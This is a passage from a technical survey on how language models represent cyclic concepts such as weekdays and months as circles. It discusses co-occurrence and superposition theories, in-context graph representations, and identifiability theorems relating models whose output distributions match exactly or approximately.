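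The logarithmic scale is suggestive, since OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, but the team chose it after the simpler scale had failed. With enough freedom to choose the distance, most smooth curves would pass this test. The result also fits poorly with strict translation symmetry, which would make the steps between consecutive years equal. GPT-2's training text may be weighted more towards recent years than Wikipedia is.

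The two theories also conflict over very short distances. If similarity falls exponentially, as exp(−d/σ), the squared distance between neighbouring vectors is about 2d/σ, which is proportional to d rather than d². The curve's measured length then grows without limit as it is divided into smaller steps, so the formula for lengths fails. Keeping only the first few waves makes the curve smooth again. That may be why Modell and colleagues had to reduce the text embeddings to a few principal components before the distances agreed. Their own explanation is that similarity in meaning involves much more than distance on a colour wheel or a calendar.

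Modell and colleagues' theory doesn't explain why similar values should have similar directions, but co-occurrence gives a reason. They do suggest that a model might benefit from a curve that bends through many dimensions, because each extra bend lets a linear map compute another function of the value, such as its square.

### Correlated features in superposition

In the original account of superposition, overlap between features is noise. Elhage and colleagues studied mostly unrelated features, though they noticed that correlated ones sometimes merge. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained similar small networks on real word counts and found that overlap can help.

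They divided Wikipedia articles into chunks and recorded which of 10,000 common words each chunk contains. A network had to compress this list into fewer numbers and rebuild it. If wᵢ is the vector for word i, and xⱼ is 1 when word j is present and 0 otherwise, the rebuilt value for word i is

ReLU( Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ )

where the sum runs over all words j, bᵢ is a learned constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If "December" and "Christmas" have similar vectors, the presence of "December" raises the rebuilt value for "Christmas". This is usually right, because the two words tend to occur together. On its own, "Christmas" came out at only 0.2 instead of 1, and in 81% of the test chunks that contained it, the other words improved the result. When all twelve months are present, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel.

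The months formed a circle in a network that compressed the 10,000 words into 1,000 numbers. PCA on the raw word counts gave the same circle, so the circle seems to come from the data. A second corpus of web text produced a circle for the days of the week. The month circle also appeared in a two-layer transformer that Prieto and colleagues trained to list the words it had seen so far.

But the circle depends on a shortage of dimensions. In an artificial version with twelve months, the network used a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten, it arranged the months as pairs of opposites and used the ReLU to remove the overlap, as in the original work on superposition. With twelve, it gave each month its own perpendicular direction, leaving no circle. As the Wikipedia networks grew, the months lost their circle before the Roman numerals lost their order.

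This seems to contradict the theory of Karkada and colleagues, in which more dimensions reproduce the circle more faithfully. The results differ because the training objectives differ. Word vectors are trained to reproduce the similarities between words, which are circular for the months. Prieto's networks are trained to reconstruct each word separately, so similarity is useful only while dimensions are scarce. A language model has to do some of both, because it must distinguish December from January but make similar predictions about snow for the two months. Larger models might therefore keep their calendar circles even when they have more dimensions than they need, but neither theory settles this for transformers.

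### Circles without correlations

Networks can also learn circles that don't come from word statistics. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, with each pair of numbers appearing only once, so no two numbers occurred together more often than others. The network still learned circles, because sines and cosines are useful for computing the answer.

They call such quantities value-coding features, meaning numbers that a linear probe can read, and contrast them with presence-coding features, which only indicate that something is there. Their second example was a network that had to output the direction from one American city to another. It learned the cities' coordinates well enough that a probe fitted on some cities explained 98% of the variation in other cities' positions. The table shows accuracy after removing parts of the learned vectors.

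| What remains | Modular addition | City directions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 100% | 97.9% |
| Only the value-coding directions | 94.0% | 93.2% |
| Everything except those directions | 3.1% | 22.4% |

Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a shape follows the correlations in the data. If it does, superposition is the more likely explanation. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the task must have produced the shape. The result is clear in small networks but ambiguous for the weekday circle in a language model, because the days are correlated in text and computing with them is also useful for answering arithmetic questions.

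### Geometry learned within a prompt

The statistics of a single prompt can also shape hidden states. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) assigned 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "sand", to the points of a four-by-four grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a random walk on the grid, a list in which each word is a randomly chosen neighbour of the one before. After enough words, the average hidden states for the 16 words formed a recognisable grid in a PCA plot. When the team placed words on a ring and listed random pairs of neighbours, the hidden states formed a ring. "Apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6 but almost opposite each other by layer 26, matching their positions on the ring.

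Park and colleagues measured the fit between the hidden states h and the graph with the Dirichlet energy

E = Σ A(i, j) ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

where A(i, j) is 1 for linked words and 0 otherwise. A low energy means that linked words have similar hidden states. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve rapidly. The team also proved that if the hidden states minimise this energy without collapsing to a point, their top principal components are the patterns that vary most slowly over the graph. On a ring, these are the same sine and cosine as in the co-occurrence theory. Karkada and colleagues suspect that the model in effect computes co-occurrence statistics from the prompt.

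In another experiment, Park and colleagues used a prompt that placed the seven days on a ring in a new order. The calendar circle remained in the first two principal components, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. The prompt may have created the new ring, but with the order they chose, the ring may already have been there. The new links form a star across the calendar circle. If each link joins days three apart, the pair with two waves per week in the table above already forms that ring. Plotting the same components for the days in ordinary sentences would show whether the prompt created it.

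The hidden states' positions affect the output. Park and colleagues moved the last word's hidden state to another word's position on the ring, changing only its top two principal components. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the new word 61% of the time, compared with 20% without the change. Changing the top three components raised this to 77%.

### Copying instead of mapping

Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that the model doesn't need a map of the graph. An induction circuit is a set of attention heads that predicts B after A if B followed A earlier. On a random walk, any node that followed A earlier is a neighbour of A, so the prediction is valid. Disabling these heads substantially reduced the model's performance.

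Such a circuit could also produce the geometry as a side effect. Its first head copies information about the previous token into the current one, and on a random walk the previous token is always a neighbour. Suppose that ten words with random vectors lie on a ring, and that each word's average hidden state becomes its own vector plus the mean of its two neighbours' vectors. A pattern with one wave around the ring grows by a factor of 1.81 and one with two waves by 1.31, while patterns with three, four and five waves shrink to 0.69, 0.19 and 0 times their size. The patterns with one or two waves dominate after a single step, so PCA would tend to show the words in a ring.

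Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, replied that both mechanisms operate. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring, using the same 16 words for both, and reported that Llama-3.1-8B represented both graphs at once in perpendicular subspaces. They argue that copying would blend the two. They also took a prompt about one graph and replaced its last hidden state with the last hidden state from a prompt about the other graph. In late layers, this transferred almost all of the preference for the other graph's links, including links that the first prompt had never shown.

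This is weaker evidence against copying than it appears. The inserted hidden state came from a prompt containing a long walk on the other graph, so an induction circuit could already have written the right neighbours into it. A normalised version of the Dirichlet energy, which should fall as the geometry improves, also rose slightly with more context, from 0.785 to 0.828. The steering results are more informative. Adding the average difference between hidden states from grid and ring prompts recovered 45% of the difference in preference, while random vectors had almost no effect. The hidden states therefore contain a usable signal for which graph the prompt uses, although that signal need not be a map of the graph.

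### What a circle from word statistics is good for

A model can learn such a geometry and then fail to use it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, gave Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models the same kind of walk. The models continued it reliably when they had to answer immediately, but struggled when a few formatting tokens came between the walk and the answer, even though the geometry was just as clear. The team also showed the models examples of a rule and asked them to apply it by naming the word two squares below a given one. On the four-by-four grid, the models got about 40% right. When the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, some models scored above 75%, so the rule was not the main obstacle.

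Calendar circles can also exist without being used for arithmetic. Word vectors contain the circle even though they have no later layers that could add months.

The circle may still help a model in a simpler way, because placing December near January lets it apply what it has learned about one month to the other when predicting words such as "snow". The experiments that replaced one day or month with another showed that later layers can also read the month from the circle. Training may therefore produce a computation that uses the circle even though the circle arose for a different reason.

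Number circles are harder to explain this way. If co-occurrence only faded with distance, numbers would form an open arch, not circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Translation symmetry would allow those periods if numbers ten apart occurred in unusually similar text, perhaps because people favour round numbers. Otherwise, the circles more likely form because they help the model do arithmetic, as in the networks trained on modular addition. Researchers could test this by training the same language model on text with and without arithmetic and checking which circles remain.

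## Theorems: what models with identical output distributions must share

Suppose one model places the days of the week on a circle, and a second model assigns the same probability to every next token after every text. The second model's weights and hidden states can still have completely different values, because rotating the residual stream and the weights together leaves every prediction unchanged. Must such a distribution-equivalent model also contain the circle? For the final layer, existing theorems answer much of this question.

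### What the output can determine

A statistical model is identifiable if its output distribution determines its parameters. Neural networks almost never meet this standard. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the parameters but not the output. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, therefore used a weaker standard, under which the distribution must determine the vectors that the network computes, but only up to an invertible linear map.

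The embedding of a text x is its final-layer vector f(x), and the unembedding of a token y is its output vector g(y). Their dot product is the token's score.

A small example shows why identical output distributions can determine a model's embeddings at best up to an invertible linear transformation. If the vocabulary is "Wednesday", "Tuesday" and "Friday", with the unembeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), then a text with the embedding (2, 1) gives these words scores of 2, 1 and 0. Tripling the first coordinate of every embedding and dividing the first coordinate of every unembedding by three changes the text's embedding to (6, 1) and the unembedding of "Wednesday" to (1/3, 0), but it doesn't change the scores. Any other invertible matrix can be applied to the embeddings too, if the unembeddings are multiplied by the inverse of its transpose. Adding one fixed vector to every unembedding also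 leaves the output probabilities unchanged, because it shifts all of a text's scores by the same amount.

Engineers could make such a change in a real transformer. Many transformers multiply each coordinate of the final vector by a learned number just before computing the scores. Tripling one of those numbers and dividing the matching entries of the output matrix by three would leave every prediction unchanged, provided the model doesn't also use that matrix to look up its input tokens.

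### A proof in a few lines

Roeder and colleagues proved that distribution-equivalent models can't differ in any other way if they have the same number of dimensions, d, and satisfy a diversity condition. Marconato and colleagues' version of the condition is that a model's embeddings span the whole d-dimensional space, and that the differences between its unembeddings also span it. Vectors span a space if every point in it is a weighted sum of them.

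To prove the result, choose any token y₀ as a reference and write g₀(y) for g(y) − g(y₀). The softmax denominator is the same for all tokens, so it cancels when we divide one probability by another:

log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = f(x) · g₀(y)

Let f̃ and g̃ be the embeddings and unembeddings of the second model. Its probabilities are the same, so

f(x) · g₀(y) = f̃(x) · g̃₀(y)

for every text and every token. By the diversity condition, the first model has d tokens whose vectors g₀ are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Make these vectors the rows of a matrix G, and make the second model's vectors for the same tokens the rows of G̃. Then G f(x) = G̃ f̃(x). Since G is invertible,

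f(x) = M f̃(x), where M = G⁻¹G̃

G and G̃ depend only on the tokens, so the same M works for every text. The embeddings f(x) = M f̃(x) span all d dimensions, so M must be invertible. Substituting M f̃(x) for f(x) in the equation for the dot products gives g̃₀(y) = Mᵀg₀(y), where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged.

Roeder and colleagues assumed that both models satisfy the diversity condition, but Marconato and colleagues point out that the proof uses it only for the first. Conversely, two models related by such a matrix always give the same probabilities. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) states the theorem as an equivalence that includes both directions. The output probabilities therefore determine the representations only up to such a matrix.

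That leaves little freedom, because with 4,096 dimensions M has about 17 million entries, and the same entries must relate the two models' embeddings for every possible text. Nielsen and colleagues note that the two networks can otherwise have different architectures and any number of layers.

Roeder and colleagues consider the diversity condition mild. It requires at least d + 1 tokens, and Llama-3.1-8B has about 128,000 for its 4,096 dimensions. If the unembeddings are initialized randomly, their differences are linearly independent with probability 1. Some models also add a fixed bias to each token's score. These models fit the formula if every embedding gets an extra coordinate that always equals 1. The remaining coordinates of two equivalent models can then differ by a constant shift as well as a linear map.

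### When part of the embedding has no effect

Marconato and colleagues extended the result to models that fail the diversity condition or have different numbers of dimensions. One of their examples shows how the simpler theorem can fail without diversity. Three tokens have the unembeddings (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their first coordinates are equal, so the first coordinate of an embedding adds the same amount to every score and doesn't affect the probabilities. A second model can add a cosine wave to that coordinate, which bends a straight segment of embeddings into a wavy curve. The two models are distribution-equivalent, but no linear map can bend a straight segment.

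In general, only part of the embedding affects the output. If we project all the unembedding differences onto the span of the embeddings, the resulting vectors span the output-relevant subspace. The dimension of this subspace is the model's effective complexity. For example, if every embedding has the form (a, b, 0) and every unembedding difference has the form (c, 0, e), their dot product is ac. Only the first coordinate affects the output, so this three-dimensional model has an effective complexity of 1. Similarly, projecting the embeddings onto the span of the unembedding differences gives the output-relevant part of the unembeddings.

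If f_R(x) is the part of an embedding that lies in the output-relevant subspace, the extended relation between the two models is

f_R(x) = M f̃_R(x)

where M is now an invertible map from one output-relevant subspace to the other. A second invertible map relates the output-relevant parts of the unembeddings, and the two maps together leave all dot products unchanged. Marconato and colleagues call this relation extended linear equivalence. Their Theorem 5 establishes that two models are distribution-equivalent if and only if they stand in this relation. The proof follows the same steps as before, with a pseudo-inverse, which undoes a matrix wherever undoing it is possible, in place of the ordinary inverse.

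Effective complexity is therefore a property of the distribution, since all models that produce the same distribution share it. A model with 4,096 dimensions and one with 2,304 can produce the same distribution only if their effective complexity is at most 2,304. At least 1,792 of the larger model's dimensions would then have no effect on its predictions.

Two trained models would have identical output distributions if both could represent the true distribution of text and training had found the best possible fit. Marconato and colleagues give reasons to doubt that models meet these conditions. A fixed number of dimensions limits what a model can express, and softmax gives some probability to every sequence, including the many that never occur in real text. The theorem also requires both models to use the same tokens, although Marconato and colleagues expect a version to hold for the tokens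 that two vocabularies share. Models whose probabilities are close but not identical need a separate analysis.

### All or none

The matrix M describes how two models differ. Marconato and colleagues used it to work out which regularities inside one model must also appear in the other. Their main example is relational linearity, an idea that goes back to Paccanaro and Hinton in 2001. Take a text s, such as "All roads lead to Rome", and a query q, such as "What is the written language?". A model represents the query linearly if there are a matrix A and a vector a such that, for every text s,

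f(s followed by q) = A f(s) + a

The equation only needs to hold in the directions that separate the relevant answers, here the names of languages. The model uses the vector f(s) to predict the word after "Rome", before it has read any question. The equation is demanding because it implies that a linear map can extract from this vector everything the model will use to choose among the answers once it has read the question.

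If the diversity condition holds and we consider all directions, we can see in one step that a distribution-equivalent model has the same property. Replacing f with M f̃ on both sides and multiplying by M⁻¹ gives

f̃(s followed by q) = (M⁻¹AM) f̃(s) + M⁻¹a

The second model also represents the query linearly, with the matrix M⁻¹AM instead of A. The same argument applies with the two models swapped, so relational linearity holds in either all or none of the models that share a distribution.

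Theorem 14 covers the general case, but requires that the directions separating the answers lie in the output-relevant part of the unembeddings, and that the directions A reads lie in the output-relevant subspace of the embeddings. Otherwise another model could distort what A reads without changing any probability. The theorem implies that if a model represents a query linearly, a linear probe followed by softmax can recover the model's probabilities for the relevant answers from the text alone, and such a probe also exists for an equivalent model.

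We can't tell from the theorem which queries a given model represents linearly. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B by asking each model about a sentence's language, its tense, whether it was true, and whether it expressed an opinion. They trained a linear probe to reproduce the model's answer probabilities from the hidden state for the sentence alone. They scored the probe against the model's own answers, right or wrong, because the definition concerns what the model predicts.

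At a middle layer, the probe's agreement with the model's top answer was about 0.90 or higher for tense and truth in both models, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For language it was 0.98 in Llama but 0.62 in Gemma. Results also varied at the final layer, which the theorem covers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence there, which is zero when two distributions are identical, was about 0.02 for tense in Llama and 0.23 in Gemma. Gemma's answers about opinions were uninformative because it gave nearly the same probabilities for every sentence, and a model that always gives the same answer satisfies the definition trivially. (Valer and colleagues put the question in an instruction before the sentence, which departs slightly from the definition.) The exact equation is therefore an idealisation that only some relations approach.

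### Parallel differences and a puzzle about PCA

Theorem 15 concerns the older observation that pairs of words in the same relation differ by parallel vectors. Marconato and colleagues first show that parallel differences leave a trace in the output. In the output-relevant part of the unembeddings, "easy" minus "easiest" is parallel to "lucky" minus "luckiest" if and only if there is a non-zero number β such that, for every text s,

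log [p(easy | s) / p(easiest | s)] = β log [p(lucky | s) / p(luckiest | s)]

This equation contains only probabilities, so distribution-equivalent models either all satisfy it or all fail it. It follows that if two differences are parallel within the output-relevant part of one model, they are parallel within that part of any equivalent model (Theorem 15). Their components outside that part can point in any direction.

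Researchers nevertheless see parallel differences in PCA plots of whole vectors, which puzzled Marconato and colleagues. If the irrelevant parts of the vectors were large, they would account for most of the variance and dominate the top principal components, so in real models these parts must be small. Perhaps the diversity condition holds and there are no irrelevant parts, or perhaps training or architecture keeps them small. The theorems can't be used to decide between these explanations, because they apply to arbitrary functions f and g, regardless of how a network came to compute them.

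### What happens to a circle

Marconato and colleagues leave open whether all distribution-equivalent models share the circular representations that Engels and colleagues found. We can answer much of this question for the final layer using the equation f(x) = M f̃(x). The derivation is not in any of these papers, but it takes only a few steps.

If both models have the same number of dimensions and the diversity condition holds, the second model's final-layer embeddings are related to the first model's by f̃(x) = M⁻¹f(x). Averaging the first model's embeddings of texts about each day of the week gives seven points. Suppose that these points, measured from their common centre, lie in a plane and form a convex heptagon in calendar order. A linear map turns averages into averages, so the second model's seven points are the images of the first model's under M⁻¹.

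An invertible linear map turns a plane into a plane, so the days in the second model can't all lie on a single line. Nor can each day have its own perpendicular direction, which would take more than two dimensions. The days also keep the same neighbours around the loop, although the loop may run in the opposite direction. This is because a line through two neighbouring corners of a convex heptagon has the other five corners on one side, and the map preserves this property.

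"One day later" also remains a linear map in the second model. If the days are evenly spaced on a circle in the first model, a rotation R by a seventh of a turn takes each day to the next. The substitution that turned A into M⁻¹AM turns R into M⁻¹RM, which does the same in the second model. Applying it seven times gives M⁻¹R⁷M, which returns every day to its starting point because R⁷ does.

If a two-output probe W reads a day's position on the circle from the first model, then WM gives the same two numbers for every text when applied to the second. Circular probes would therefore fit both models equally well. But the points may not form a circle in the second model's own space, because M can stretch and shear.

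### Seven days after a stretch

Even a simple map can cause severe distortion. Suppose the seven days lie on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), and M⁻¹ is the matrix diag(3, 1), which triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged.

| Day | Position in the second model | Distance to the next day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | (3, 0) | 1.37 |
| Tuesday | (1.870, 0.782) | 2.55 |
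| Wednesday | (−0.668, 0.975) | 2.11 |
| Thursday | (−2.703, 0.434) | 0.87 |
| Friday | (−2.703, −0.434) | 2.11 |
| Saturday | (−0.668, −0.975) | 2.55 |
| Sunday | (1.870, −0.782) | 1.37 |

Consecutive days are all 0.87 apart in the first model, but between 0.87 and 2.55 apart in the second. In the second model, Tuesday is closer to Sunday (1.56) than to Wednesday (2.55), and the closest day to Wednesday is Saturday (1.95). The days still lie in calendar order around the ellipse, but a researcher who lists each day's nearest neighbours would not recover that order.

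The map to the next day is now

(x, y) → (0.623x − 2.345y, 0.261x + 0.623y)

which takes Monday's (3, 0) to Tuesday's (1.870, 0.782). It is no longer a rotation in the ordinary sense, since it changes the lengths of vectors, but it still returns to the start after seven steps.

Methods that rely on angles would also give different results. The cosine similarity between neighbouring days was 0.62 for every pair, but now ranges from −0.20 (Tuesday and Wednesday) to 0.95 (Thursday and Friday). When Engels and colleagues grouped dictionary vectors in Mistral, they removed links with a similarity below 0.5. With one vector per day, that threshold would split this ring into two groups, Sunday to Tuesday and Wednesday to Saturday.

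PCA depends on lengths too. On the original circle, both directions have the same variance. After the stretch, the first direction has 90% of the variance, and a stronger stretch would make the days appear to lie on a line. A map could also leave the circle round and multiply every direction outside its plane by ten, which might push the circle out of the top components.

The plot can mislead more seriously if the days occupy more than one plane. The co-occurrence theory of Karkada and colleagues predicts this, because faster waves place the days on additional circles in other dimensions. In the worked example for the week, the calendar circle accounted for 66% of the variation, and a second circle, with Friday next to Monday, accounted for 23%. An equivalent model could stretch the second circle's plane by a factor of three. That circle would then account for 73% of the variation, and the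 top two components would show the days in the order Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday. The calendar circle would still exist in dimensions with less variation.

Distribution equivalence also restricts where the days can lie on the loop. If they are evenly spaced on a circle in one model, they must lie on an ellipse in every equivalent model. The lines from Thursday to Friday, from Tuesday to Sunday and from Wednesday to Saturday must also stay parallel to each other, with lengths in the proportions 1 to 1.80 to 2.25.

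Researchers can get distances that all equivalent models share by measuring between lists of scores. Nielsen and colleagues shift the unembeddings to sum to zero, which makes each text's scores sum to zero as well. The probabilities then determine the scores completely, so the distance between the scores for a Monday text and a Tuesday text is the same in every equivalent model.

### Irreducibility depends on the coordinates

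The same freedom affects the two indices that Engels and colleagues use to decide whether a feature really needs several dimensions. The ε-mixture index, which looks for the narrow strip that contains the most points, is safe. It evaluates v · f + c for every possible vector v and constant c. If an invertible matrix B changes the feature from f to Bf, then

v · (Bf) + c = (Bᵀv) · f + c

As v runs through all vectors, so does Bᵀv. The index therefore takes its maximum over the same strips, and each strip's width adjusts because it is a fixed fraction of the typical distance from the line. For the days of the week, the best strip contains two of the seven points both before and after the stretch.

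The separability index can change under an invertible linear map because it is minimized only over rotations. Consider points spread evenly over a square. Their two coordinates are independent, so the index is zero and the feature is reducible. Shearing the square by moving each point (x, y) to (x + y, y) gives a slanted parallelogram. The coordinates would be independent only if this shape were an upright rectangle, and no rotation makes it one. Even the best rotation leaves 0.36 bits of mutual information between the coordinates. No line contains a positive share of the points either, so the sheared feature is irreducible by the exact definition.

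The definition could therefore count the same information, in the same number of dimensions, as two features in one model and as a single irreducible feature in a distribution-equivalent model. The multi-dimensional superposition hypothesis has a similar weakness, because it requires the subspaces of different features to be nearly perpendicular. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but the linear map diag(3, 1) turns them into (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.8.

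A small change repairs the definition of irreducibility. Instead of rotations, allow every invertible matrix B when splitting the feature into parts:

f → Bf + c = (a, b)

The feature is reducible if some choice of B and c makes the parts independent, or makes one of them vanish on part of the distribution. The repaired separability index is the lowest mutual information between the parts over all choices of B and c. If another model contains the feature in a stretched or sheared form, the possible splits are the same, so the index is unchanged. The index is zero for the sheared square because one of the allowed matrices undoes the shear.

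The weekday circle passes this stricter test. Its seven evenly spaced points had an index of 1.95 bits when only rotations were allowed. The index falls to 1.09 bits when all invertible matrices are allowed, which is still far from zero. The best split then uses two directions that are not perpendicular.

Searching over all matrices takes more computation than searching over angles. To avoid this, one can first rescale the points so that their variance is the same in every direction, and then try rotations as before. After rescaling, the points of two equivalent models differ only by a rotation or reflection, so both models get the same score. This score is zero in exactly the same cases as the repaired index. The seven days on a circle already have equal variance in every direction, so their score would stay at 1.95 bits.

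Engels and colleagues used PCA to select the planes in which they computed both indices, and PCA may select different planes in an equivalent model. Neither repair prevents this.

### What the theorems leave free

If the diversity condition fails, one model can contain a circle while an equivalent model does not. With the same three tokens as before, whose unembeddings are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), only the second coordinate of the hidden state affects the probabilities. Suppose one model places the seven days on a circle in these two dimensions. Another model can make identical predictions by keeping the second coordinate and setting the first to zero for every text, which collapses the circle onto a line with the days in the order Wednesday, Tuesday, Thursday, Monday, Friday, Sunday, Saturday. Equivalent models must share a circle only if it remains a closed loop after projection onto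 the output-relevant subspace.

Models with identical output probabilities share any circle in those probabilities by definition, so this requires no theorem. Wurgaft and colleagues found one such circle, formed by the days of the week.

The larger gap concerns the middle layers, where researchers have found most of the circles, including the calendar circles in GPT-2 and Mistral. Lee and colleagues warn that identifiability results of this kind apply only to the representation just before the scores and do not establish claims about earlier layers. This matters in practice because probes and steering tend to work best in the middle of a model. In one study that Lee and colleagues cite, covering concepts from refusal to truthfulness, both worked best at the fifteenth of 28 layers.

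The proof doesn't carry over directly to earlier layers, because it relies on the scores being dot products of the embedding with fixed vectors, and the computation from a middle layer to the output is non-linear. One model could represent Monday as a point on a circle at layer 8, while another gives each day its own perpendicular direction there and converts these directions into the same final embedding in later layers. If the second model had a different number of layers, it would have no obvious counterpart to layer 8. Such differences occur in practice: Zhong and colleagues trained networks on modular addition, and only some of those that mastered it arranged the numbers in circles. A theorem about middle layers would therefore need assumptions about how a model computes its predictions, in addition to the predictions themselves.

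## Approximation and measurement: how far real models share their geometry

Separately trained language models never assign exactly the same probabilities, so no real pair meets the conditions of the exact theorems. Whether models with nearly the same probabilities are nearly equivalent depends on how one measures the difference between those probabilities. If they are, a linear map takes one model's circles to the other's with a small error.

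### Nearly equal predictions, different circles

The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p and q are two models' probabilities for the next token after some text, it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

where the sum runs over every token y. For example, if one model gives two tokens 90% and 10% and the other gives them 80% and 20%, the divergence is 0.037. To compare whole models, researchers average it over many texts. Pretraining reduces the same quantity, because the gap between a model's loss and the lowest achievable loss equals the divergence between the true distribution of text and the model's.

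Unlikely tokens hardly affect the divergence. Suppose a token has a probability of one in a million in one model and one in a billion in the other. Its score relative to a likely token differs by 6.9 between the models, but the token adds only 0.000007 to the divergence.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the divergence between two models' output distributions can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map relates their embeddings. In a two-dimensional version of their construction, all output vectors have the same length ρ but point in different directions. Each text's embedding is closest in direction to the output vector of its most likely token, so the embeddings form one cluster per token. The second model has the same output vectors assigned to different tokens, and each token's cluster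 moves with its output vector. Every text keeps its most likely token, and only the ranking of the other tokens changes.

Increasing ρ makes both models more confident, so unlikely tokens matter less, but it doesn't move the embeddings. When Nielsen and colleagues raised ρ from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if a linear map relates two sets of vectors perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relationship, never rose above 0.001.

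The same construction can reorder the days of the week. Suppose two models each have seven output vectors, one for each day, evenly spaced around a circle, and an embedding of length 1 that points at the correct day. The first model has the days in calendar order, while the second has them in the order Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday.

| Length of the output vectors | Probability of the correct day | KL divergence | Distance between the scores |
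| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 76% | 0.99 | 13.2 |
| 10 | 96% | 0.37 | 26.5 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 0.018 | 52.9 |
| 30 | 99.998% | 0.0006 | 79.4 |

The two models in the last row make almost identical predictions, but the days form a circle in calendar order in one model and a circle with Friday next to Monday in the other. A linear map from one circle to the other would explain none of the variation. The models differ only in which wrong days they assign the highest probabilities. After a text whose answer is Monday, these are Tuesday and Sunday in the first model, and Friday and Thursday in the second.

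The first row suggests why real models may not behave like this. When a model gives its answer a probability of only 76%, shuffling the circle produces a large divergence, about 1. Mistral 7B's errors in weekday arithmetic were mostly one day short, so it gives neighbouring days noticeable probability. A language model also uses the same final vectors for many other predictions, which the seven-day example ignores.

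### Image classifiers and wider networks

Shuffled clusters also appeared in ordinary training. Nielsen and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and limited the embeddings to two dimensions. Each class formed a cluster. In both runs they compared, the truck cluster was next to the automobile cluster, but its other neighbor was the ship cluster in one run and the horse cluster in the other. The two models had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18) but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55.

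But the KL divergence between the models was about 1.1, so their predictions were not nearly identical. The experiment shows that equally good models can arrange the classes differently, which is a weaker result than the theorem. Two dimensions are also unusually restrictive, because a class on a ring can have only two neighbours. A model with thousands of dimensions can place trucks near automobiles, ships and horses at once.

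In a second experiment, the networks classified points in a plane by their angle from the centre. The team trained twenty networks at each of several widths, from 16 to 256 neurons per layer, and kept those with over 90% accuracy. Wider networks had more similar output distributions, by a measure the team designed, and more similar embeddings. This is encouraging for large models, although the embeddings again had two dimensions and the task was very simple.

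### Closeness that does guarantee similarity

That experiment used the log-likelihood variance distance, which compares how each token's log-probability varies from text to text in the two models, and how log-probabilities vary between tokens for a given text. Because it uses logarithms, a drop in probability from one in a million to one in a billion counts as much as any other thousandfold drop. Nielsen and colleagues proved that if this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions.

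The dissimilarity can't exceed 1, so for a model with 4,096 dimensions the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.00012. The two CIFAR-10 models were about 1.55 apart. The theorem also requires a stronger form of the diversity condition, which must hold for every choice of M tokens from almost the whole vocabulary.

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, the 2026 paper by Nielsen and colleagues, uses a simpler measure. Logit is another word for a token's score. First shift each model's scores so that they average zero for every text. The squared logit distance is then the sum of the squared differences between the two models' scores, averaged over texts. The last column of the weekday table gives this distance, which grows as the KL divergence shrinks. The paper proves that

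mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (mμ)

where d is the logit distance, m the number of dimensions, and μ the variance of the scores along the weakest of the m directions in which they vary. The only special condition is that μ is above zero. Trained models probably satisfy it, but if μ is small, the models' scores have to match very closely for the bound to say much.

A second bound covers embeddings and unembeddings together. It requires every set of m tokens to have linearly independent output vectors, measured from any reference token. It divides the logit distance by the smallest factor by which any of these sets stretches a vector, so a single pair of tokens with almost identical output vectors could make the bound useless.

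The KL divergence limits the logit distance only if every token has at least some minimum probability τ after every text:

d² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) · KL

With Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary, τ can be at most about 1/128,000. At that value, the factor in front of the KL divergence is about 71 million, and it is larger for real models because they give many tokens far lower probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues showed that a better proof could not improve the dependence on τ by much. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for two language models with similar losses.

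The difference between the two measures matters when engineers train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". In one experiment, the teacher classified images of birds, and a linear probe could read attributes such as crest colour from its embeddings with 92% accuracy. Students that minimised the KL divergence classified the birds as well as the teacher did, but probes read the attributes from their embeddings with only 6% accuracy, compared with 3% for guessing. For students that matched the scores, probe accuracy was 72–75%. The KL students also ended up with a larger KL divergence from the teacher than the others did, so they may have failed partly because they imitated it less well. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet repeated the experiment with language models.

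### Earlier layers

All these bounds concern the final vectors, while researchers found most of the circles in earlier layers. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, proved a result for earlier layers by adding an assumption about the computation that follows them. Suppose that training determines the network's outputs uniquely, and that the later layers change small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L in either direction. The hidden states of two training runs then match up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most

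c √(2L + L²) Δ

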